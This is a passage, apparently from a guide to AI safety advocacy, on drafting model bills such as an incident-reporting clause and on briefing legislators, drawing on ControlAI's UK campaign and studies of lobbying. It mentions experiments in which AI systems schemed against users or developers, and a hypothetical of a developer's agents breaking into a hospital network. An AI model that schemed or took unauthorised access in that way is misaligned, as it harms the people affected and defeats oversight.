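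| Main authors | Treasury officials | Justice Department and senators | A commission led by members of Congress |

In all three cases, someone with official standing already had the proposal when the event happened, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often an outside group's draft succeeds.

### When legislators copy a text

Outsiders have a better record in American state legislatures. The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, is an organisation of businesses and mostly conservative legislators that writes "model bills", complete texts for members to introduce in their own states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used leaked documents and plagiarism software to find out who introduced them. Ideology mattered, but legislators were also more likely to use ALEC's text if they had little experience, few staff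 and little time for policy work.

Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found a similar pattern in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), although they studied copying between states rather than from an interest group. They measured how closely the wording of later laws followed earlier ones as a policy spread. Legislatures that met for less of the year, paid their members less and employed fewer staff copied more of the earlier text.

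Legislators often introduce bills that outside groups drafted. In 2019 reporters from *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to search for copied language, and identified at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that came almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them, about one in five, had become law. This doesn't show that copying improved a bill's chances, since groups presumably send their models to places where they expect to win.

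For an AI safety group, a full text is therefore most useful in a state with a small, part-time legislature, and least useful in Congress, where members can call on official drafters. In California, which has a full-time legislature with a large staff, aides will want to write their own version. Copying also requires a willing legislator, and ALEC's texts go to people who have already joined ALEC. A law that another state has passed may be the easiest text to offer, because its sponsors can point to existing compliance, which they can't do with a think tank's model bill. The Illinois sponsors, for example, could tell colleagues that companies were already complying with much of their text.

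AI companies can do the same. If they supply a short, simple model bill to states whose legislators have no time to compare alternatives, the weakest text may spread fastest.

### Drafts for advanced AI

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, the most complete model bill from any AI safety group. No member of Congress introduced the bill, which would have created a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems, made developers liable for serious harm, and allowed officials to halt dangerous work in an emergency.

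The bill showed that worries about advanced AI could be turned into statutory language, and it gave the group something specific to discuss with aides. But its parts depended on one another. A licence needs an agency to issue it, the agency needs a budget and staff, and the emergency powers need officials who know which companies are training what. An office that wanted only one part would have had to separate it from the rest. The bank rescue suggests that this inflexibility matters, since the Treasury could replace its main policy within days without returning to Congress.

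Chatham House is more ambitious and wants a draft for governments around the world. It expects that a major disruption will probably be needed to break the deadlock over AI, and it looks for lessons in earlier emergencies, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19. Its example of a ready-made agreement is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led work on a text to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. According to Chatham House, the text was fully drafted years before governments agreed to the amendment in 2016, and having it ready made the agreement faster.

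The example supports drafting proposals early, but it gives less support to the idea that a crisis will get them adopted. Governments adopted the amendment when enough of them had come to support it, not in the weeks after a disaster. They were also amending a treaty that already had members, meetings and a record of success. No comparable treaty exists for advanced AI, so a prepared agreement would have to set up the institution as well as the rules. The nearest equivalent for a national campaign is to amend a law that an agency already enforces.

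### Writing an incident-reporting clause

A duty to report incidents is a good provision to prepare, because several states have enacted one and it can stand alone or go into a larger bill. A first draft might read:

> The developer of a covered AI system must report a serious incident to the Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the incident has occurred. A developer that knowingly fails to report is liable for a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each day of delay.

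The definition of "covered AI system" decides who has to comply. The simplest test is the computing power used in training, such as the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the Casar bill. It is easy to check, but it misses small specialised models. In a commentary on the remit of a German AI security institute, LawAI warns that a definition limited to general-purpose models could leave out genome models that might help someone design a pathogen, while a very broad one could spread the institute too thinly. A drafter could combine a computing threshold with a short list of dangerous abilities, and let the agency update both.

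Leaving the whole definition to an agency would be slower. The 2022 cyber-incident law required officials to write rules on who must report and what. They proposed rules in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, but missed their October 2025 deadline to finish them. Companies had no duty to report in the meantime.

The clause should also list what counts as a "serious incident". The list could include a death, damage above a set amount, theft of a model, and an AI system gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers. The clause should cover systems that a company is still testing. If it covered only released products, a developer whose experimental agents broke into a hospital's network would not have to report it.

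*Trigger.* Suppose such a break-in happens at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. An engineer notices odd traffic on Wednesday, and at 4 p.m. on Friday the security team concludes that the company's own agents were probably responsible. New York counts the 72 hours from reasonable belief, so the report would be due at 4 p.m. on Monday 8 March. Counting from the break-in would put the deadline on the morning of Thursday 4 March, before anyone had an explanation, and counting from a confirmed finding would let the company postpone the report by continuing to investigate.

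California's 15-day limit would move that deadline to 20 March. The right deadline depends on what the report is for. Officials who might warn other hospitals need it within hours or days, while researchers who study patterns can wait a month. One solution is to require a short first notice and a full report later. The deadline is also a natural point for compromise. A 2021 Senate bill would have given companies 24 hours to report cyber incidents, but the law that passed gave them 72.

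The clause on who receives the reports could name the federal cybersecurity agency, which already handles computer break-ins, or the Commerce Department, which has staff who test AI models. In the House, a bill about the cybersecurity agency would normally go to the Committee on Homeland Security, and one about the Commerce Department's testing staff to the Committee on Science. A group that knows the aides on one of these committees has a reason to prefer the matching agency, provided it could do the job. The clause should also say whether other agencies, Congress and the public can see the reports, since companies will ask for secrecy.

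*Penalty.* Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company *L* in lost business, and that if it stays silent there is a chance *q* that the truth comes out anyway. If it does, the company loses the business and pays a fine *F* as well. Silence then costs *q*(*L* + *F*) on average, and reporting costs *L*. Reporting is cheaper only if:

*F* > *L*(1 − *q*) / *q*

With $20 million of business at stake and a 50 percent chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $20 million. The fine in the draft clause would reach that amount after 40 days of silence, while California's is capped at $1 million. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough. These figures are assumptions, and companies also obey laws for other reasons, but the formula is still useful in a negotiation. A group that has to accept a lower fine should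 ask for stronger whistleblower protection in return.

For this clause, the provisions to keep are probably the coverage of internal testing and the "reasonable belief" trigger. Covering internal testing lets the government learn of incidents at the stage when developers know least about a system, and the trigger prevents companies from choosing when to report them. A group could compromise on the exact deadline and some confidentiality and still have a law worth passing.

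### How drafts fail

Drafts go out of date faster than their authors expect. In spring 2008 Swagel and Kashkari, full-time specialists with access to the banks, planned for a fund of $500 billion, partly because outside economists had estimated that American institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. By September, about five months later, the Treasury was asking for $700 billion, and Jester and colleagues recall facing an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets in October. In AI, a threshold based on computing power can become obsolete when somebody trains a strong model with less of it, as DeepSeek did. An aide who sees an old number in a draft will also conclude that nobody is keeping the draft up to date.

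A draft may also address a different kind of incident from the one that occurs. A group that has prepared rules for AI-assisted pandemics will have little to offer after a run of thefts by AI agents. It could try to attach its rules anyway, as Leahy did with crime victims' funds, but he chaired the committee. An outside group that does this may look opportunistic, and aides will remember it. Several short provisions for different kinds of incident are more likely to include one that fits than a single long bill is, although each one adds to the work of revision.

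Some drafts fail because of who wrote them. An aide who receives a finished bill from a campaign group has to ask what the group wants, what it has left out, and how the member would look if a journalist traced the wording. The 2019 search for copied bills showed that reporters can do this with software. An agency may also object, as DARPA did to Carson's study. The usual remedy is to hand over an outline and let the member's office and the official drafters write the text. The group then loses most of the credit and control of the wording, and it has to check each new version for changes such as "reasonably believes" becoming "has confirmed".

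## Briefing legislators and counting the results

Advocates need someone in a legislature to read their draft, but most start out knowing nobody there. ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it began briefing members in late 2024. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, has described it twice. Her first account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), runs to mid-May 2025, and her second runs to February 2026. By then she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. About 42 percent were with MPs, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

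Akash Wasil tried something similar in Washington in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety. He had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, which he later described under the name Orpheus in a written dialogue with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

### Getting a first meeting

García Martínez started with parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI. That was slow and reached few people, so she also wrote to members she knew nothing about. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If an office didn't answer, she kept writing until it did. She thinks a reply depends on being near the top of the inbox at the right moment, because members get so much mail. Nobody got angry with her and some thanked her, though she says parliamentarians rarely tell visitors what they dislike.

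Wasil sent a short email to the congressional aides who cover technology, explaining where he worked and that he was preparing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. Many replied, but he doubts he would have got so many meetings on another subject. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and aides badly wanted someone to explain AI. An advocate who sends the same email now will probably get fewer replies, because many more people are offering to explain it.

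Constituents can also go through a legislator's local office. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* recommends phoning the office to ask for an in-person meeting, which can often happen within a week. A senator's AI aide will be in Washington, so the local meeting is mainly a way to get that aide's contact details.

Writing to every office turns up unexpected supporters, but it can also fill a calendar with meetings with members who have little say over a bill, since they are easier to meet than committee chairs. In Congress, a group with two or three staff should probably approach the relevant committees before other offices.

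In Britain, the AI industry concentrates on ministers, who control most legislation. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. ControlAI mostly met peers and backbench MPs, who have no government job. Nobody publishes a record of MPs' meetings, so the industry may have met many of the same people.

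### What to say in 45 minutes

A ControlAI briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two of its staff usually attend. Beforehand, García Martínez checks Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the parliamentarian has said about AI. She assumes no technical knowledge. Of the first 70 or so parliamentarians she briefed, 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech.

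She begins by quoting the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and she hands over the list of signatories. If she warned of extinction on her own authority, she would have to prove it to someone who had never heard of her. Some parliamentarians suspect the chief executives of exaggerating to attract investors. She answers that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same.

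Next she explains why these people are worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on large amounts of data and can't say in detail how the result works. She describes AI as "grown, not built". She waits until then to bring up experiments in which AI systems schemed against their users or developers, because a listener without this background could easily take them for science fiction or assume that the system must be conscious.

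She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that the products are safe before anyone uses them. A sceptic can answer that AI is too different from a bridge for the comparison to hold. She is happy to argue the point, but the argument can use up the meeting. She also brings a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, which found that 87 percent of the British public supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. The poll shows that a vote for such a rule would be unlikely to annoy constituents, though it doesn't show whether many of them would notice.

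García Martínez keeps all this simple because a parliamentarian who signs something will have to defend it later without her help. When someone disagrees, she tries to find the belief behind the objection. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. She suggests asking someone who believes this whether boards always prevent harm, since most people know they don't.

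Offices also want something to keep. García Martínez brings recent newspaper articles, and members often ask for them before she offers. Wasil's response to the federal agency ran to more than 20 pages, which he later thought was far too long. Halfway through his meetings he printed a single page on his organisation and its ideas, and wished he had done so from the start. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* provides a four-page briefing to leave with an office and a one-page card for the advocate's own use. The card describes ControlAI's 140 briefings as "congressional", although they took place in Britain. An error like that would do more harm in the four pages that stay with an aide, so someone outside the group should check them first.

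### The request and the next step

A parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through one explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has mentioned possible next steps earlier in her conversations.

She first asks legislators to sign ControlAI's statement. It reports the 2023 warning about extinction and says that specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. It asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A member of the governing party can sign this without opposing the government, because ministers had already promised the regulation.

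Before leaving, the advocate asks the member whether a colleague might also be interested, and requests an introduction if she can't reach that person herself. An introduction is useful in itself, and it also shows that the member thought the meeting was worth a colleague's time.

Wasil had nothing comparable for aides to sign. He mostly asked for their views on his ideas, which included a licensing system for advanced AI, and many asked whether he had drafted a bill. He hadn't, and he says he would bring one if he made the trip again. He sent his finished response to everyone he had met and wrote personally to the most interested. A minority kept sending him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals, and he thinks most of the trip's effect came from them.

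He ended up with about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. At that rate, a group that wanted ten such allies would need about 150 meetings, though a rate based on four people could easily be wrong by half.

British parliamentarians' staff have to pass on what they hear, so they ask more questions than members do and are more open about what they haven't understood. García Martínez therefore tries out new arguments on them first.

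### How the number of supporters grew

According to García Martínez, the number of supporters rose slowly to about ten, then steadily to 40 or 50 as the group kept giving briefings. After that, each new signature took less effort as supporters introduced colleagues. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

Readers can check this against published counts. The May 2025 figure is an estimate based on her statement that one in three of the parliamentarians she had met by then had signed. ControlAI (2025) announced the November total, and California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported the December total.

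| Date | Supporters | New supporters per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 | – |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 23 | 4 |
| Early November 2025 | 85 | 11 |
| Second week of December 2025 | just over 100 | 13 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

Growth sped up during 2025, as she says, but then slowed in the months when she thought it was accelerating. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "over 125". The easiest recruits may have signed already, or the staff may have moved on to harder requests. Scotland and Wales also held elections two days after the May count, and some of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures may have lost their seats.

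Her two accounts also contain better evidence of spread than the curve does. Between the first and the second, she briefed at most about 56 more parliamentarians, while the number of supporters rose by more than 75. Even if all 56 had signed, about 20 supporters would have come some other way, and if only half had signed, nearly 50 would have.

Parliamentarians persuading one another would explain this, but so would several other things. Some parliamentarians she briefed before May may have signed months later, and her colleagues may have held briefings without her. Emails from constituents brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. García Martínez also acknowledges that deepfakes were spreading and AI was visibly advancing, which would have made any group's message more welcome in late 2025 than a year earlier.

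ControlAI could separate some of these explanations by asking each new signatory who or what prompted them to sign. If colleagues prompted them, most new signatories should come from the same parties, committees and regions as earlier ones. If deepfakes did, new signatories should come from across parties, committees and regions at about the same time.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

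To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI.

About three ControlAI staff worked on the UK Parliament for 16 months, or about four staff-years, and the campaign gained about 31 signatories per staff-year. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before they were briefed, 48.5 percent signed afterwards.

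The table shows the same calculation for the other campaigns, using lgonza's figures. It leaves out two of the eight because one recruited local councillors and the other recruited voters.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
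| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | 8–33 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The figures don't establish lgonza's claim that ControlAI's briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's campaign did, because Zero Hour's range runs from well below ControlAI's rate to well above it. ControlAI's rate is still impressive for a group that began without contacts, famous supporters or an established organisation behind it. The other campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, so lgonza didn't favour ControlAI by choosing weak ones for comparison.

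But the supporters in the table did very different things. To join the Conservative Environment Network, an MP only had to accept some broad principles. The Big Ask's 412 names come from an early day motion, a kind of petition for MPs that commits them to very little. Signing ControlAI's statement is a bigger commitment, because it uses the word "extinction". Since the rates of 31 and 6 count different acts, they don't show which campaign was more efficient.

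How many staff to count is also debatable. ControlAI employed 9 to 15 people over the period, and some of those outside the parliamentary team worked on publicity and tools for constituents, which also helped to bring in signatures. Counting everyone would give a rate of 6 to 10 signatures per staff-year. That is too low, because some of them worked on other countries, so the true rate lies somewhere between the two figures.

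Not all the signatures came from briefings, either. If ControlAI's roughly 160 meetings had all been with uncommitted politicians, a success rate of 48.5 percent would have produced 78 signatures, not 125. That rate also applies only to people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to persuasion than those who never replied.

The conflict of interest could affect all of these choices. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft before publication. The authors disclose this and invite criticism. They also conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A comparison of signatures can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how much a signature reduces the risk.

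The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, which the government announced as a bill 18 months after the campaign began and Parliament passed in 2008. After a similar length of time, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and the amendment NC12, which MPs had not yet considered. A campaign can also lose signatories at an election. In 2024 the Conservative Environment Network's group of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49.

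### Results in North America and Germany

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 legislators in about nine months, and ControlAI staff testified at a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. By August 2026 ControlAI counted more than 30 Canadian supporters. But on its Canadian *Campaign Statement* page, one MP signs for all Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total may include people ControlAI never briefed. The Canadian request is also bolder than the British one, because it calls for an international ban on superintelligence.

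In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in about nine months. At that rate, one person can reach about 100 offices a year. ControlAI now says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025. Its page on the US work gives figures for briefings and constituents' messages but not for supporters, so nobody can calculate an American equivalent of the 48.5 percent.

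Progress has been slower in Germany. In April 2026, ControlAI's German *Campaign Statement* page listed one supporter. It also named Canada as the country that should negotiate the ban, presumably because someone had adapted the Canadian text without changing the country's name.

Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, takes the early results abroad as a sign that its methods work in other countries. The number of briefings supports this view, since ControlAI had briefed 279 legislators by March 2026 and more than 400 by August. It is harder to say whether the briefings change as many minds abroad as in Britain. Canada's rate of about three signatures for every ten legislators is similar to Britain's in its first six months, though the Bloc Québécois may distort the Canadian figure.

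### Telling a good meeting from a polite one

Wasil and García Martínez warn that a pleasant meeting proves very little. Aides are supposed to be kind to visitors, and no parliamentarian will say a briefing wasted their time. A group should instead count actions that require effort or political risk from the legislator. The table gives ControlAI's British results as of May 2026.

| Result | What it costs the legislator | Number |
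|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Less than an hour | more than 160 |
| Signature on the statement | Possible ridicule from colleagues or the press | 125 |
| Public statement in their own words | Having to explain and defend the view | 20 |
| Co-sponsoring the amendment NC12 | Time, and perhaps goodwill within the party | 11 MPs |
| Law containing the proposal | A vote | 0 |

Some legislators have done more than sign. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued for banning superintelligence in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Ahmed (2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, is leading a push to have AI formally recognised as a security threat. A few legislators like them may be worth more than 50 signatures from members who never mention the subject again.

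In Congress, a group could count votes, co-sponsors, questions at hearings and wording that a committee adopts. It should write down this list before it starts, since a group can find something encouraging in almost any campaign afterwards. It should also record what each legislator had said and done about AI before the briefing, because someone who already supported regulation and then co-sponsors a bill may not have needed persuading.

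Even a politically risky act can have several causes. In September 2026 the British government refused to support a ban on superintelligence. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, a group of large economies. He cited the view of the AI Security Institute, the government's own experts, and disclosed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on a government department, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but these other possible causes make it hard to tell how much credit it deserves.

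A group can learn more about its effect by briefing offices in a random order. Suppose it wants to reach 120 offices and has time for 60 in the spring and 60 in the autumn. It can brief the most important committee chairs first and draw lots for the order of everyone else. At the end of the summer, it counts how many offices in each half have co-sponsored an AI safety bill. The two halves should be similar in other respects, and both will have followed the same news, so a large difference probably comes from the briefings.

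If 27 of the briefed offices and 3 of the others have co-sponsored a bill, the result is clear. If the numbers are 9 and 3, the result is only suggestive, because chance alone would favour the briefed offices by that much about 6 percent of the time. Demanding acts such as co-sponsorship are rare, so a small group will often get only a suggestive result, and may have to combine several years of data or share figures with other groups.

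The method also works poorly if legislators who have had a briefing persuade colleagues who haven't, as ControlAI hopes they will, because the two halves will then look alike and the briefings will seem useless. ControlAI can reduce this problem by drawing lots among whole state delegations, whose members talk mostly to one another, but it will then have fewer units to compare. During a crisis, it should stop drawing lots and meet anyone who is willing.

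### Blunt warnings and modest requests

Advocates often argue about how alarming to be, which involves deciding both how frightening a warning to give and how much to ask for. A group can combine a frightening warning with a small request, as ControlAI did in Britain. About half of the uncommitted politicians it briefed signed a statement that warned of extinction but asked only for regulation the government had already promised.

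Later events suggest roughly how many legislators would accept a bolder request. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support it. The government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 members of the two Houses were on ControlAI's list. If nearly all of the 70 came from that list, roughly three-quarters of those 93 were ready to back a ban less than two years after the first briefings.

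García Martínez gives two reasons for being blunt. Advocates who believe humanity might die out do not help legislators by hiding that belief, and a group that changes its message for each audience will lose people's trust once they talk to each other. She found less difference between the parties than she had expected, and thought a member's background in computing or interest in problems such as the environment mattered more.

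Wasil was more cautious in 2023. He usually mentioned loss of control over AI as one danger among several, and later thought he should have emphasised it more. Many aides already found it plausible that AI could threaten humanity, but they were glad somebody else was working on it and had no plans to do so themselves. Those aides needed a specific task that their boss might agree to, rather than more alarm.

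The American campaign has also attracted a kind of criticism that the British one could avoid. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a TIME report that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on Sanders's. The piece presents the American bill as a socialist import from London. One article in a partisan outlet doesn't show that Republican offices agree, and Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that ControlAI has shared its own draft bill with offices from both parties. But an aide checking who is asking for a meeting will find this sort of article. In a later review of his dialogue, Wasil advised foreign groups in particular to explain what a policy would do for the United States, because American officials judge proposals by that standard rather than by what is best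 for humanity.

ControlAI's American request is hard to scale down because the group says it doesn't support policies that fail to address extinction risk. This keeps its position clear, but an aide whose boss will never back a ban can do little with the request. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 came from modest requests, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident. Another group could take those modest requests to the same offices. A single group could also propose both a ban and a smaller measure if it said openly that it regarded the smaller measure as a first step.

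The possible harm from bluntness is harder to measure than the benefit. If JohnofCharleston is right that officials quietly stop listening to people they consider "not serious", the harm will be among the half who didn't sign. ControlAI could look for it by recording how many of them accept a second meeting. A group could also test its opening by putting the extinction statement in the first line of half its invitations, chosen at random, and in an attached page in the other half. Every office would receive the same information, so offices that compared invitations would find no inconsistency. The group would learn which version got more meetings and, a year later, more co-sponsors.

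## Keeping a working relationship with staff

An aide may forget a briefing within six months, or may have been replaced by then. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that members of Congress consult people they already trust, often their own aides, before they consult outside experts. It also asserts, without testing the claim, that groups with years of contact with aides tend to get a hearing fastest when a policy window opens.

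Repeated contact with staff could help an advocacy group for three reasons. A busy office may use the group's free work. An aide with an hour to settle a question may rely on a source who has been right before. The aide may also think of the group when the subject comes up. Researchers have run experiments on free help and on whose information legislators believe, but there is little evidence on which groups aides remember.

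### Free work for a busy office

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly give free labour, policy analysis and political intelligence to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy.

They wanted to explain some odd facts. Lobbyists spend most of their time with supporters, although undecided legislators would seem the better target. Campaign donations also look too small to buy much. By one estimate they cite, farm groups gave a legislator only about $180 extra around the votes on the 1985 farm bill. Many public-interest groups have no campaign money, yet congressional offices invite them to testify and sometimes seek them out.

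Their explanation is that a legislator's office is short of time. The legislator cares about several subjects, but progress on each takes work, and the office has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in one subject and, by doing some of the work on it, increases what the office can do without changing what the legislator wants.

Advocates can add more to an office's work on AI by sharing that work than by freeing up an aide's time. Suppose an aide has ten hours a week for policy work and spends two of them on AI. If an advocate spends two hours writing a speech that would have taken the aide just as long, and the aide divides the saved time in the usual way, AI gets 24 minutes of it and other issues get the rest. If the advocate instead offers an hour of work on an AI amendment for every hour the aide puts in, the aide spends the usual two hours, the advocate adds two,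 and the amendment gets four. Hall and Deardorff think shared work of this kind is the more realistic picture, because only the office can file an amendment or win over the member's colleagues.

The theory implies that advocates should give the most help to their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, who can make more progress with an hour of work than other members can. It also implies that advocates should leave opponents alone and rarely spend time on the undecided. ControlAI did the opposite by writing to parliamentarians it knew nothing about, but a new group has to find its allies before it can help them.

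Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on an objection from the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Lessig accepts that lobbyists subsidise legislators, but points out that help is not equally available on every subject, so legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests also support. This corrupts the process even though nobody takes a bribe. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer. Not all of that concerned AI, but a safety group with a few employees can't match the companies' volume of lobbying. It has to offer something they won't, such as an analysis of how a company could evade a clause.

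### A trial of free help in Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration lends academic researchers to congressional offices. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. The trial concerned policy on children and families.

Programme staff first met aides in each participating office to ask what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The staff then formed teams of researchers with the right expertise, trained them in how Congress works, and set up meetings with the aides. They hoped the aides would keep coming back with new questions. Offices in the comparison group received only publicly available research materials.

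The clearest effect was on the text of bills. Over six months, 23.3 percent more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced a bill on children or families that used research evidence. Crowley and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean percent or percentage points, but in a sample of this size the gap is somewhere between 6 and 11 offices. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on the subject, so the programme changed the content of the bills rather than the number of offices introducing them.

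A bill counted as using evidence if it cited a study or merely called for one, so the measure doesn't show that the bills were better or that any of them passed. The trial is evidence that aides use free expertise when they draft bills. Because the programme did no lobbying, the trial isn't evidence that aides would insert a clause an AI safety group wanted.

The programme had less effect on aides' attitudes. Aides in the programme valued research as a way to understand an issue about 7 percent more than other aides did, but they didn't value it more for designing a specific policy or arguing about an existing proposal. Because the researchers tested three attitudes and found one modest difference, that difference could be due to chance.

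A standing relationship should lead aides to bring their questions to a helpful contact, and the offices in an earlier pilot did so. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, or about eight each, including requests for briefs, speakers and policy analysis. These offices had agreed to work with researchers, so an average office would probably ask for less.

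Researchers in the trial's comparison group, who got only a standard training course, engaged less with policymakers as the months went by, while those in the programme kept up their involvement. An advocacy group that introduces an academic to a committee aide should therefore expect to arrange the second and third conversations too.

### Whose information legislators believe

Trust is harder to test than free labour, because legislators tend to trust people who share their views. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in a southern state that involved 76 legislators and 16 bills to help military veterans. A staff member of the bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed each legislator in person on four bills that Zelizer had picked at random. The briefings covered the problem, the cost and the change in the law, and the caucus endorsed none of the bills.

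Legislators co-sponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. Most of the increase came from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that information does more to help allies act than to convert opponents.

The experiment's briefings also pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. About 76 percent of the legislators who had heard about the error voted for the bill, compared with about 93 percent of those who had not. This is at most suggestive evidence that an aide's trusted source can hurt a bill as well as help it, because Zelizer singled out this bill afterwards as the only one that drew any opposition on the floor.

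Conditions favoured the briefings because legislators had few other places to learn about these bills. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, but none worked for veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee. An aide who covers AI in 2026, by contrast, hears from far more people than anyone could answer. Zelizer says in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview, that he held the meetings himself, so some of the effect may be due to his skill.

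In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then tested lobbyists' influence. They ran one experiment in the same southern legislature and three in a northern one with a large professional staff. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a measure. In the south this meant co-sponsoring a bill, and in the north it meant tweeting in favour of a budget item or bill.

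| Who provided the information | How | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Caucus staff member, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Two emails | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and more willing to believe a nonpartisan member of staff. But by chance, the staff member's briefings covered more of the popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gain from those briefings fell to 4 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The same staff member took part in the earlier experiment, so Zelizer presumably gave these briefings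 too. The evidence for trusted insiders therefore comes mainly from the earlier experiment, and possibly from only one person's briefings.

The experiments behind these discouraging results measured the value of one more briefing or email from a familiar person, not the value of being familiar. All three lobbyists already had strong ties to the legislature as a whole, including the legislators they did not brief. The veterans' advocate, for example, had been an intern in the legislature and had interviewed its members on a public-access television show.

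Camp and colleagues also looked at whether contact in two successive years worked better than contact in one. Legislators who heard from the college lobbyist in both years posted support 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those who heard from him in neither year. Those rates represent one post and two posts, so the difference is almost no evidence about the effect of repetition. Zelizer had earlier found that briefings had more effect on legislators who also took cues from briefed colleagues, which suggests that repetition helps.

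The timing of the lobbying is a further limit, because the bills already had nearly final wording and the budget items were on their way to a vote. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when committees are still drafting and chairs are choosing what to take up. A standing relationship with an aide is mostly useful at that stage.

### Meetings outside the office

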